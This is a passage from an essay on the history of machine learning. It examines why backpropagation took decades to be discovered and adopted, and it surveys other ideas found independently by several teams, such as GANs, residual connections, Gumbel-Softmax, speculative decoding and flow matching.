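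Widrow blamed the sharp thresholds, and later events support him. According to Widrow and Lehr, in 1987 his group devised a rule for training several layers of threshold units. The next year David Andes, of the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the thresholds in that rule with smooth curves. Widrow and his students then recognized that the new rule was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. Changing one component had turned their approach into the method they had lacked in the 1960s. Unlike researchers in 1962, though, Andes had a reason to try smooth curves, because backpropagation was famous by 1988.

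The neuron model can't be the whole explanation, because smooth units were available. Rosenblatt's 1962 book discusses units with continuous outputs, and Amari was training hidden units by gradient descent five years later. Most researchers had no reason to look for a slope. Hinton told the Radical Blog that people who studied how connections between neurons should change were typically not trying to derive their rules by gradient descent on an overall objective. Someone who starts with a rule for correcting individual units may never notice that a step function lacks the slope that gradient descent needs, while someone who tries to calculate the slope of an error measure soon will.

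### Distrust of gradient descent

Gradient descent stops wherever every small change makes the error worse, even if the error there is far higher than the lowest possible. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, expected networks to get stuck at such local minima. He had also been disappointed by a learning machine of his own. Werbos later wrote that this machine estimated the slope of the error by nudging its settings one at a time. If so, Minsky had lost faith in gradient descent because of a machine that had no efficient way to find the slope.

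In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of networks with one trainable layer. For example, such a network can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They added that, in their intuitive judgment, extending the approach to more layers would be sterile.

Neural network research was already declining before this book appeared, although popular histories often blame the book for the field's collapse. The editors of the leading 1963 collection of AI papers left neural networks out. By about 1966, Widrow had moved to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines, and Rosen's group was starting work on a robot. The book may well explain why so few people worked on the problem in the 1970s, but it can't explain why nobody solved it in the early 1960s. It may even have helped in the end, because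 Rumelhart read it and concluded that somebody had to find a way to train more than one layer.

Even Hinton, who wanted neural networks to succeed, distrusted backpropagation. When Rumelhart described it to him in 1982, he objected that hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical corrections and so stay identical, a problem that random starting weights solve. He then objected that the network would get stuck in local minima. He did try the method, looking for an obscure effect in which a network relearns old material unusually fast, but lost interest when the effect didn't appear.

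Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units whose learning rule he found more beautiful. After more than a year of trying to improve it, he found that it got stuck in local minima as well. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, and everyone refused, arguing among other things that real neurons send only on-off signals. He wrote the program himself in a weekend. At first he thought it had failed, because the hidden units had not formed the binary codes he expected, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

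Rumelhart also had doubts about backpropagation. At a 1983 meeting he had slides ready on it and on another method, and at the last minute he chose to present the other method. He and Hinton therefore lost two or three years, partly because of objections that a short experiment could have answered. Their 1986 results suggested that local minima were rarely a problem in practice, but Minsky and Papert remained unconvinced. In 1988 they pointed out that a network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn to tell whether an odd number of its four inputs were on, and they expected the method to deteriorate on larger problems. They were wrong, but showing this convincingly took more than two decades and much larger computers.

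### Slow computers

Minsky also said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for backpropagation, but Papert said that anybody could have run the early demonstrations in the 1960s without much funding. The amount of computation involved supports Papert. Rumelhart's group trained a network to compute "exclusive or" in 558 passes through the four possible inputs, or 2,232 presentations. If each presentation took about a hundred arithmetic operations, the whole experiment took under a quarter of a million operations, which a large 1960s computer could have done in minutes at most. The training was also efficient by Minsky's standard, since he said that "efficient" learning in the 1960s meant a few thousand trials.

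Slow computers limited how impressive a demonstration of backpropagation could be, though they did not prevent its derivation or a first demonstration. In 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text. After about 12 hours of training on a VAX minicomputer, it was 95% accurate on the words it had practiced and 78% on new text from the same speaker. NETtalk appeared on prime-time television. In 1970, a network that computed "exclusive or" would not have been shown there, and few researchers could have afforded to train one like NETtalk.

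In a discussion of *the perceptron controversy* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that neural networks could not have worked 20 years earlier because the silicon they needed would have been unaffordable. Early computers saved money by reusing a small amount of circuitry for every calculation, whereas networks benefit from doing many calculations at once. The argument is good for large, useful networks, but it doesn't apply to the small ones that could have shown other researchers that the method worked.

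### Work that did not reach the people who needed it

Werbos had a working method but spent most of the 1970s failing to interest anyone in it. By his account, his Harvard committee first doubted that it would work and asked for theorems, then told him to find a patron. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist, told him the idea was either already known or wrong. Werbos showed Minsky published recordings in which nerve activity varied continuously, but Minsky was unwilling to contradict the biologists' official model of the neuron. In 1972 Werbos cut the idea down to a 20-page paper on training multilayer networks. The committee then agreed it would work, but considered it too simple for a Harvard doctorate.

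Werbos's later difficulties were more mundane. The method first appeared in the manual for a statistics program at MIT, where few neural network researchers would have looked. In 1975 he lent his thesis to the pattern recognition researcher Laveen Kanal, who let it get buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title, *Beyond Regression*, had mentioned training neural networks. Werbos's 1978 article on work for the Defense Department mentioned the method but omitted the appendix explaining it because of page limits. At the Department of Energy he applied the method to a natural gas model, and officials who found the results politically sensitive held up publication for years.

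Most of this comes from Werbos, who had reason to feel wronged. But Minsky confirmed that he had known of the idea and thought it impractical, and Kanal himself told the story of the neglected thesis. Nobody in these accounts found a flaw in the mathematics, yet the method went unadopted for about ten years despite a correct derivation and a determined advocate.

Linnainmaa's work had even less effect on neural networks. His thesis was in Finnish, and Griewank writes that it got little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa from Argonne in the late 1980s. Language was probably a minor obstacle, though, because the control theory version had been available in English since 1960. Differences in vocabulary mattered more. In *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, Werbos (2006) notes that the method has names such as "reverse mode", "full adjoint method" and "backpropagation". Someone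 who looked up one name would not have found work that used another. *Programming Paradigms*, a 1989 magazine column for programmers, repeated a colleague's remark that backpropagation had to be discovered three times "before the discovery stuck".

### From 1986 to 2012

After 1986 backpropagation spread quickly among people already interested in neural networks. That group grew from about 200 to about 1,200 people in two years, and by 1989 LeCun and colleagues were using backpropagation to read handwritten postal codes. Other machine learning researchers were harder to persuade. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell says in *Machine Learning*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast on the field's history, that neural networks were "really in disfavor" during the 1990s and early 2000s. In computer vision, many researchers preferred to design features by hand and train a single layer on top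 of them.

Graphics processing units (GPUs) made much larger networks practical. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications for each example, and none depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor (CPU) performs only a few at a time and loses much of its speed waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. A GPU, originally designed for drawing images, can do thousands at once. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats with a paper from a year later in which two CPU cores and four GPUs solved the same task.

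Large networks also need a lot of data, because with only a few examples they can memorize the answers instead of learning patterns that apply to new cases. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two GPUs to train a network on about 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet. The network had 60 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk, and won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. They also used newer techniques, such as randomly switching off hidden units during training to discourage memorization.

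GPUs were probably necessary for this success but not sufficient. Some of the work on GPUs and neural networks that Hooker cites dates from 2004, eight years before the contest. Researchers still needed large labeled datasets and better training techniques, and most of the field had little interest in returning to neural networks.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long wait for deep neural networks, which have many layers. She argues that most of the algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but that the CPUs of the time were so badly suited to multiplying large matrices that training deep networks was impossible. Engineers built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited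 logic programs better than neural networks, and none had enough customers to pay for continued development. Hardware developed for video games eventually solved the problem.

She argues that software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited reasoning with logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. This surely discouraged some people, but Hinton wrote his first backpropagation program in LISP, in a weekend. As with hardware, the obstacle was much greater for building a large system than for testing an idea.

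Hooker's explanation is convincing for much of the delay after 1986. It explains little of the delay before Werbos, when people lacked an idea they could have tested on the machines they had. She concedes that it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best evidence that the problem persists is from 2019, when Paul Barham and Michael Isard described the difficulty of training capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on chips optimized for standard networks. Since a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, nobody is likely to build one for an unproven idea.

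Later writers have extended this argument to other causes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) adds the choice of tests. Once a type of model becomes fashionable, more people tune and improve it, and researchers can mistake the resulting gains for evidence that the model is inherently better. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), based on interviews with language processing researchers, describes a "software lottery". Researchers used to write their own code for each project, but now share a few software packages and tend to choose the methods these make easy. Even those who most disliked the programming language Python used it for most of their work.

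*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues in partial reply that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it. They can help create a market for chips that are not yet widely available by developing algorithms for them. This is realistic for a large research community, but much less so for a lone researcher like Werbos. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery also speeds up work on ideas that fit the chips, and warns that designing hardware around transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as generating text by diffusion.

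Whether today's hardware helps a rediscovered method depends on the calculations the method needs. Today's chips are built for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in backpropagation's forward and backward passes, so anyone who derived it again could run it at full speed. A lost method that needed a different kind of calculation might run slowly on these chips and look like a failure to the person who rediscovered it.

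### Which obstacles could return

| Cause | Effect on derivation | Effect on adoption | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off neurons | Large | Moderate: a reason to reject the method | Gone |
| Distrust of gradient descent | Moderate | Large | Gone, but other mistaken theories could replace it |
| Slow computers | Small | Large, especially after 1986 | Gone for small tests, not for the largest |
| Separate fields and vocabularies | Large | Moderate | Reduced by online search |
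| Rejected or buried papers | Small | Large before 1986 | Could recur |
| Fashion | Moderate: few people working on the problem | Large | Could recur |
| Unsuitable hardware and software | Small | Large | Gone for methods that fit current chips |

Software has removed much of the labor of testing an idea. Baydin and colleagues list four ways to get derivatives: working them out by hand, changing the inputs slightly and measuring the effect, using computer algebra, and automatic differentiation. With automatic differentiation, a researcher can write down a new kind of network and get its gradients immediately, so an experiment that took Hinton a weekend can take minutes. This helps less with reinventing backpropagation itself, because the software relies on reverse-mode differentiation to calculate these gradients. If people lost that method, they would lose that part of the software too.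 They would still have smooth units and textbooks on gradient descent, and they could use the other ways of getting derivatives to check a new method on a small network.

Small experiments also settle only some disputes. Hinton could test his worry about local minima in a weekend, but he could not test Minsky and Papert's doubts about large problems that quickly. If a lost method had clear benefits only in very large models, someone who rediscovered it would need a lot of money to demonstrate those benefits, and would have to persuade whoever controlled the computers before having the evidence.

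The history of backpropagation can make rediscovery look very slow. In the 1960s, three capable groups knew exactly which problem they had to solve and had the necessary mathematics, but failed because of an assumption that seems obviously mistaken only in hindsight. Researchers today may share an equally mistaken assumption, and better computers won't help them test an alternative that nobody thinks of.

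Few groups worked on the problem, and most of their members had left the subject by the late 1960s, so the long delay is unsurprising. Once interest returned in the early 1980s, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all found the method or a close relative within about three years, on computers far weaker than today's. This would be unlikely if the derivation were exceptionally difficult. It suggests that the rate of rediscovery depended mostly on how many people were working on the problem and whether they assumed that neurons had to be all-or-nothing.

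If backpropagation were lost today, people would therefore probably find it again sooner than they first did, because far more of them would be looking and they would start with smooth units and gradient descent. But the long delay suggests that a method that conflicts with something most researchers believe could stay lost for a decade or more, even if many people needed it. Whoever found it again might have as much trouble getting others to consider it as Werbos did.

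## Other machine learning ideas invented more than once

Other machine learning ideas have also had several discoverers, though backpropagation might be unusual because so many fields had a use for gradients. Some ideas reappeared after years or decades, while others occurred to two or three teams within months. Cases with long gaps are more relevant to a lost method, but it is harder to tell whether the later team worked independently, or even had the same idea.

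### Associative memory

An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. In the simplest version, each unit is 1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the product of their values in the stored pattern. To store (1, −1, 1), the network sets the weight between the first and third units to 1 and the other two weights to −1. If it then starts from the damaged pattern (1, 1, 1), the second unit receives −1 from each of the others and switches to −1, which restores the original pattern.

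In 1972, Amari, who had trained hidden units by gradient descent in the 1960s, published a network that learned to associate patterns. Schmidhuber lists similar work by Teuvo Kohonen and Kaoru Nakano from the same year. The physicist William Little analyzed a related network in 1974, and another physicist, John Hopfield, published the version now called the Hopfield network in 1982. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton.

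All of these networks store memories in the weights between pairs of units. Amari and Little updated every unit at once, whereas Hopfield updated one at a time. He also defined an energy, calculated by multiplying each weight by the values of the two units it connects, adding up the results and reversing the sign. He showed that no update can raise this energy, so the network always settles. In the example, the energy falls from 1 to −3.

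Schmidhuber describes Hopfield's paper as a republication of Amari's network with an analysis of how much it could store. This undervalues Hopfield's energy argument, but Hopfield did draw on earlier work, citing Little's paper and later papers by Amari. The three papers from 1972 are better evidence of independent discovery, though Amari and Nakano both worked in Japan and may have known of each other's research.

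### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A 3-by-3 filter that slides across a 28-by-28 image has nine weights, while connecting every pixel to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 614,656. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic design in 1979, alternating layers that detect features with layers that shrink the image, but he did not train it with backpropagation.

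After Rumelhart's group made backpropagation famous in 1986, three other groups used it to train convolutional networks: Alex Waibel's for speech in 1987, Wei Zhang's for letters of the alphabet in 1988, and LeCun's for handwritten digits in 1989. Zhang's network was a modified version of Fukushima's, and LeCun's group acknowledged Fukushima's network as a forerunner. In this account, then, only Fukushima discovered the convolutional design, though more than one group may have independently decided to train it with backpropagation.

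Even those three groups were not fully separate. Hinton co-wrote Waibel's best-known paper on the method, and LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in 1987 and 1988. Rumelhart's group had also trained a small network with shared weights in 1986. Zhang, working in Japan, is the most likely to have taken the step independently. The eight-year gap between Fukushima and Waibel was mostly due to the lack of a known training method, and the combination came quickly once one was available.

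### Residual connections

Backpropagation multiplies slopes, and the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 0.25. If all the weights are 1, a signal that passes back through ten layers shrinks to at most 0.25^10, about a millionth of its original size, so the early layers barely learn. A residual connection avoids this by adding a layer's input to its output:

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*).

The slope is now 1 + *F*′(*x*), so the signal can survive even when *F*′(*x*) is close to zero.

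Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analyzed the problem of shrinking signals in his 1991 diploma thesis. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter reply to a 2026 essay by Schmidhuber, akmaier also credits the thesis with the remedy, a connection with a fixed weight of 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used it in the long short-term memory (LSTM), a network for sequences that carries information across many time steps. In May 2015 Schmidhuber's group adapted it to very deep networks, called highway networks. In December a team at Microsoft published ResNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber (2025) says in *Who invented deep residual learning?* that the ResNet paper is the most cited scientific article of the century so far.

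A highway layer computes

*y* = *T*(*x*) · *H*(*x*) + (1 − *T*(*x*)) · *x*,

where *H*(*x*) is the layer's usual output and the gate *T*(*x*) is a learned number between 0 and 1. Schmidhuber calls ResNet a highway network whose gates are always open. This is not quite true of the formula above, because its single gate divides the output between *H*(*x*) and *x* and cannot pass both in full. ResNet corresponds to a version with two separate gates, both fully open, which the highway team's more general formula allowed.

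The difference between highway networks and residual networks seems to matter little in practice. Schmidhuber reports that they perform about equally well on ImageNet. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2017) derives both from the idea that successive layers refine a single estimate. The two designs do the same job with similar resources, so they count as the same method.

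It is much less clear that the Microsoft team behind ResNet found residual connections independently. They cited highway networks as concurrent work, so they knew of them before publishing, and the LSTM had been well known for years. The encyclopedia article *Residual neural network* also lists older networks with "short-cut" or "direct" connections. ResNet is best described as a simplification and a very convincing demonstration of an idea already in print.

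### Two networks trained against each other

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into images, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator tries to maximize, and the generator to minimize, the quantity

E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))],

where *x* is a real image and E means the average. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to make more realistic ones.

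In 2010, Olli Niemitalo described on his blog an arrangement similar to Goodfellow's generative adversarial networks. One network would fill in missing parts of the data, and another would try to tell the result from the real thing. Niemitalo never built it, and the first network had no random input, so it would always have given the same output for the same surrounding data. There is no sign that Goodfellow had seen the post, which makes this a fairly good case of independent invention.

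Schmidhuber traces the idea behind GANs back further, to his own 1990 work on artificial curiosity. A "controller" network chose actions, and a second network predicted their effects. The second network learned to minimize its prediction error while the controller learned to maximize it, which drove the controller toward situations the second network could not yet predict. Schmidhuber argues that a GAN is a special case in which the environment returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the controller's output belongs to a given set.

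In both systems, two networks compete. But a newly generated picture is almost never an exact copy of a training picture, so an environment that checked whether the picture was in the training set would nearly always return 0. In a GAN, the discriminator is also trained on real pictures, a step that Schmidhuber's short comparison leaves out. A reader who had learned from the 1990 work how to make a system explore would still have had to work out how to make it imitate.

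Goodfellow's group responded to a comparison with another of Schmidhuber's methods, predictability minimization, from 1991. That method uses a contest to encourage a network's hidden units to be independent of one another, while a GAN is trained entirely through the contest. Goodfellow says he thought of GANs during an argument in a Montreal bar, and that the program he wrote that night worked the first time. In 1990, computers were far too slow for a comparable test on realistic images.

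### Fast weights and attention

In March 1991 Schmidhuber described a network that programs the weights of another network while it runs. In one version, the first network produces two lists of numbers for each item it reads, which researchers now call a key *k* and a value *v*. It then adds their product to the "fast" weights of the second network. Given a query *q*, the second network returns

Σᵢ *vᵢ* (*kᵢ* · *q*),

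so each stored value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This is similar to how associative memories store patterns. It is also the calculation in what researchers now call linear attention, as Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed formally in 2021.

Transformers, which date from 2017, compare queries with keys in the same way as fast weights but normally pass the scores through an exponential function before weighting the values. If two keys match a query with scores of 10 and 6, simple proportions would give their values weights of 62.5% and 37.5%, whereas the exponentials give 98.2% and 1.8%. A standard Transformer can therefore concentrate much more sharply on one item. It also keeps every key and value, whereas fast weights combine them all in one table of fixed size, which saves memory on long texts but lets similar items interfere with one another.

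akmaier accepts that the 1991 work contained the mechanism of linear attention but not the combination that made Transformers so useful, which included multiple attention units working in parallel and calculations suited to modern chips. This is a reasonable division. Schmidhuber had an efficient relative of the Transformer's central operation, and the rest of the design came much later.

The Transformer team drew on a form of attention that Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues developed for translation in 2014, which let a program look back at relevant words in the original sentence. Schmidhuber had worked on a different problem, so the team could plausibly have reached the idea independently. But in 2016 Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues published a paper on using fast weights to attend to the recent past, which connected the two lines of work before the Transformer appeared.

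### Gradients through random choices

Rediscoveries that came only months apart are easier to verify. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, which introduced the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a few hidden numbers, partly at random, and learns to reconstruct the data from them. In January 2014, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra described a closely related system in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*. Both teams trained a second network to infer the hidden numbers from the data.

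They also faced the same obstacle, which was how to send gradients back through a random draw. Suppose the model draws a hidden number *z* from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Both teams, in effect, wrote the draw as

*z* = μ + σ · ε,

where ε is random noise that does not depend on the weights. If μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε happens to be 0.5, then *z* = 2. Its slope is 1 with respect to μ and 0.5 with respect to σ, and backpropagation can continue as usual.

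Kingma and Welling used the reparameterization trick to turn an autoencoder into a probabilistic model, while Rezende's group presented a broader set of rules for gradients through random variables. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling stated that the other team had worked independently. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) adds Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla as a third independent team, but limits the claim to variational inference, the approximation that such models use. Outside variational inference, engineers had long used similar derivatives to study simulations. One of them was Yu-Chi Ho, who had sat on Werbos's thesis committee.

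Writing the draw this way doesn't work for a choice among separate options. A known method for making such a choice at random adds Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the largest total. But a small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change which option is picked, so the slope is zero. Threshold neurons had caused the same problem in the 1960s.

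In November 2016 two teams solved it in the same way. Maddison and colleagues called their solution the Concrete distribution, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, called theirs Gumbel-Softmax. Instead of picking a winner, both give each option a share,

*yᵢ* = exp((log π*ᵢ* + *gᵢ*) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *gⱼ*) / τ),

where π*ᵢ* is the option's probability, *gᵢ* is the noise and τ controls how sharp the choice is. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and noise of 0.2 and 0.9, the first option narrowly wins. Its share is 54% when τ is 1, 81% when τ is 0.1, and almost 100% when τ is 0.01.

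The two formulas are identical apart from their symbols, but the teams used them differently. Jang and colleagues also proposed making a hard choice in the forward pass and using the smooth version only in the backward pass. Maddison and colleagues paid more attention to keeping the probabilities in the training objective consistent with the smoothed choices.

Jang and colleagues wrote that Maddison and colleagues had independently found the same distribution, known as the Gumbel-Softmax or Concrete distribution. But the teams included people at Google Brain and DeepMind, which had the same parent company, and both teams cited a 2014 paper by Maddison and colleagues on Gumbel noise. Both teams also used automatic differentiation. Maddison and colleagues began from the observation that it "just works" once a random step has a usable gradient, so researchers knew to look for a replacement that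 had one.

### Speculative decoding

Language models normally write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full run of the model. In November 2022 Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google proposed letting a small, fast model draft several tokens, which a larger model then checks in a single run. A DeepMind team published the same method in February 2023.

Both used the same rule to keep the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If the small model gives a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Suppose the small model gives A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The system accepts half of the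 A's and all of the B's, then replaces the rejected A's with B's. The result is 30% A and 70% B, matching the large model.

Leviathan's team reported a two- to threefold speedup, and DeepMind's team reported similar gains on a much larger model. The DeepMind team acknowledged the earlier paper, said they had worked independently and agreed that the central idea was the same. As with Gumbel-Softmax, the teams shared a parent company, and outsiders cannot check whether either had heard about the other's work. Still, the ideas match exactly, and both teams had the same incentive because large models were expensive to run.

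### Three routes to the same training target

The three ICLR papers on rectified flow, stochastic interpolants and flow matching first appeared online in September and October 2022. All three methods start with random noise and move it gradually until it resembles real data. A neural network *v*(*x*, *t*) gives the velocity at position *x* and time *t*, where *t* = 0 is pure noise and *t* = 1 is finished data.

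The difficulty was how to train the network. Earlier versions of this approach, called continuous normalizing flows, simulated the whole journey again and again during training, which took a great deal of computation. The new method needs no simulation. It draws a noise sample *x*₀, a real example *x*₁ and a random time *t*, and then finds the point on the straight line between them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* · *x*₁.

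The velocity along this line is its derivative with respect to time, *x*₁ − *x*₀. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖².

For instance, suppose the data are single numbers, the noise sample is 1, the real example is 3 and *t* is 0.25. The point on the line is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and the network should output 3 − 1 = 2.

**Rectified flow.** Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) wrote down this target directly in *Flow Straight and Fast*. They wanted to turn samples from any collection into samples from any other, such as human faces into cat faces, and chose straight lines because a computer can follow them in very few steps. In the example, their loss for a guess *v* is (*v* − 2)².

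**Flow matching.** Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, started from clouds of probability. For each real example, they imagined a cloud of noise that shrinks until it has a small final width σ_min around that example. Their point and target are

*x*ₜ = (1 − (1 − σ_min)*t*)*x*₀ + *t* · *x*₁ and *x*₁ − (1 − σ_min)*x*₀.

With σ_min = 0.01, the example gives a point of 1.5025 and a target of 2.01. As σ_min approaches zero, they approach 1.5 and 2. The team also proved that training on these separate clouds gives the same gradients as training on the overall flow, which nobody can calculate directly.

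**Stochastic interpolants.** Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants*, treated probability like a fluid and asked what velocity would account for the changes in its density. They allowed any smooth path *I*ₜ from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and minimized the average of

|*v*|² − 2*v* · ∂*I*ₜ/∂*t*.

For a straight path the derivative is again *x*₁ − *x*₀, so the loss in the example is *v*² − 4*v*, which equals (*v* − 2)² − 4. Subtracting a constant does not change where the minimum lies, so the best guess is still 2.

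Many lines can pass through the same point at the same time. Noise of 2 and a real example of 0 also give a point of 1.5 at *t* = 0.25, but with a velocity of −2. If these were the only two lines through that point and equally likely, the best prediction would be their average velocity, 0. The trained network approximates the average velocity of all lines through each point, which *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) writes as E(*Ẋ*ₜ | *X*ₜ = *x*). All three teams wanted the network to learn this average, and each showed that moving the noise at this velocity produces the right distribution of data.

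The methods are the same only when they all use straight lines. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden preferred a curved path, cos(π*t*/2)*x*₀ + sin(π*t*/2)*x*₁, which in the example gives a point of about 2.07 and a target of about 3.75. Liu and colleagues added a procedure that retrains the model on its own output to make its paths straighter. Lipman and colleagues showed that their framework also covers diffusion models, the leading image generators of the time, which learn to remove noise step by step.

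There is good evidence that the teams worked independently. Lipman and colleagues wrote that the other two teams had reached similar objectives "concurrently", and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden called the other papers "co-incident works". The teams worked at different institutions and derived the target in recognizably different ways. They must have written these acknowledgments after the other papers appeared, but the derivations would have been hard to produce in the few weeks between the first paper and the last. The papers probably appeared so close together partly because the teams were preparing submissions for the same conference.

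The three teams did draw on common sources. All of them knew the recent work on diffusion models, which had shown that a deterministic flow could replace a random process. Lipman's team and the interpolant team both discussed two earlier attempts to avoid simulation, from 2021 and 2022, and Lipman had co-written both. Lipman's team also noted that one of its main theorems follows from a 2021 result by Stefano Peluchetti. A large part of the mathematics in the three papers was already in print elsewhere by October 2022.

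*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists uses of the idea in generating images, video, speech and proteins and in controlling robots, and credits all three teams. It also names related methods from 2023, so people kept finding variants after the first papers appeared.

### Schmidhuber's claims and adumbrationism

Schmidhuber argues that his group in Munich published the principles behind GANs, Transformers, residual networks, pre-training and distillation in 1990 and 1991, and that later researchers received credit for republishing them. He quotes a critic's objection that he is "part of history not a historian". He answers that he knows this history better than most people and has a duty to document it, and that future historians can correct any bias.

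akmaier replies that describing an idea in a technical report is different from making it work reliably at scale, and that the people who did the latter were not just following old blueprints. But akmaier also accepts Schmidhuber's rule that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a popularizer for popularizing it. They therefore agree on much of the history. What remains in dispute is how close the early ideas were to the later ones.

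The main danger in such arguments is what Merton called adumbrationism, the habit of looking for vague forerunners of an idea once it has become famous and reading into them insights that their authors did not have. He distinguished true rediscoveries, in which two formulations are the same in substance or serve the same function, from looser resemblances. In an anticipation, the earlier work overlaps with the later work but does not draw out the same consequences. In an adumbration, the earlier work foreshadows the later idea only vaguely.

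Two questions help separate a rediscovery from an adumbration, or vague foreshadowing. Could someone who knew only the earlier work have built the later method from it? Had anyone noticed the connection before the later method became famous? The table applies these questions to Schmidhuber's main claims.

| Earlier and later work | Could a reader have built the later method? | Was the connection visible early? | Best description |
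|---|---|---|---|
| Highway networks and ResNet | Yes, by opening two gates | Yes, in the ResNet paper | Same method |
| Hochreiter's 1991 thesis and ResNet | Partly: it dealt with time steps, not layers | Yes, through LSTM and highway networks | Anticipation |
| Fast weights and linear attention | Yes | Partly, in 2016 | Same central calculation |
| Fast weights and the full Transformer | No: most of the design is missing | Partly, in 2016 | Anticipation |
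| Artificial curiosity and GANs | Only by adding real examples and a new goal | Partly: Schmidhuber summarized the contest in 2010 | Anticipation |
| Distillation in 1991 and later | Mostly: one network learned to imitate another | Unclear | Probably the same method |

Schmidhuber's claims are stronger than the charge of adumbrationism suggests. The early ideas are all more than vague hints, and his 2010 summary of the contest between two networks appeared four years before GANs. But he tends to describe anticipations as if they were complete inventions. His comparison of dropout with Stephen Hanson's 1990 method has a similar weakness. Dropout randomly switches off whole units, whereas Hanson's method made the weights random. Both add noise during training, but someone who read about one method would not automatically think of the other.

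As with backpropagation, these cases count as multiples only if the later researchers had not heard of the earlier work. Schmidhuber has also searched his own group's old reports much more thoroughly than anyone has searched those of most other laboratories, so a similar search elsewhere might turn up more forerunners, some genuine and some vague.

### What the cases have in common

In the cases where reinvention took only months, the discoverers already agreed on the problem. They wanted a gradient through a random choice, a flow they could train without simulation, or a faster way to run a large model. They also had most of the same tools, including automatic differentiation, diffusion models, and published work on Gumbel noise. They could test their ideas with fairly little computation. Jang and colleagues, for example, used small images of handwritten digits.

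The slower cases usually lacked at least one of these. Fukushima had no backpropagation to train his network, and Schmidhuber's group had computers far too slow to show what fast weights could do with large amounts of text. In 1990 few people were asking how a neural network could generate realistic pictures. By 2016, unlike in the days of threshold neurons, researchers knew that they needed a slope, and two teams found the same smooth replacement, Gumbel-Softmax, within days of each other.

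More people are also doing machine learning research. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite more than 4,000 machine learning papers a month in 2023, with the monthly number doubling roughly every 23 months. They argue that researchers in crowded subfields are bound to work on the same problems and reach similar results. Because failures usually go unpublished, researchers may also unknowingly repeat one another's unsuccessful experiments. Leaving failures unpublished could also delay a rediscovery if many people tried a weak version of a lost method and gave up without reporting it.

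GoogLeNet and VGG, two image recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel in 2014, are a loose example of duplication. Both teams showed the value of greater depth, but their designs differed. VGG stacked many layers of small filters, while GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side.

### Important ideas with one known discoverer

Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, these cases leave out the ideas that only one team found. Several important machine learning methods have no widely recognized second discoverer:

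- **The LSTM (1997).** Its gated memory cell became the standard way to process sequences for about two decades. Later designs with similar gates mostly came from people who already knew it.
- **Connectionist temporal classification (2006).** Alex Graves and colleagues developed this way of training a network on speech or handwriting without marking where each sound or letter begins.
- **Batch normalization (2015).** Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy sped up training by rescaling the signals inside a network, using averages over a group of examples.
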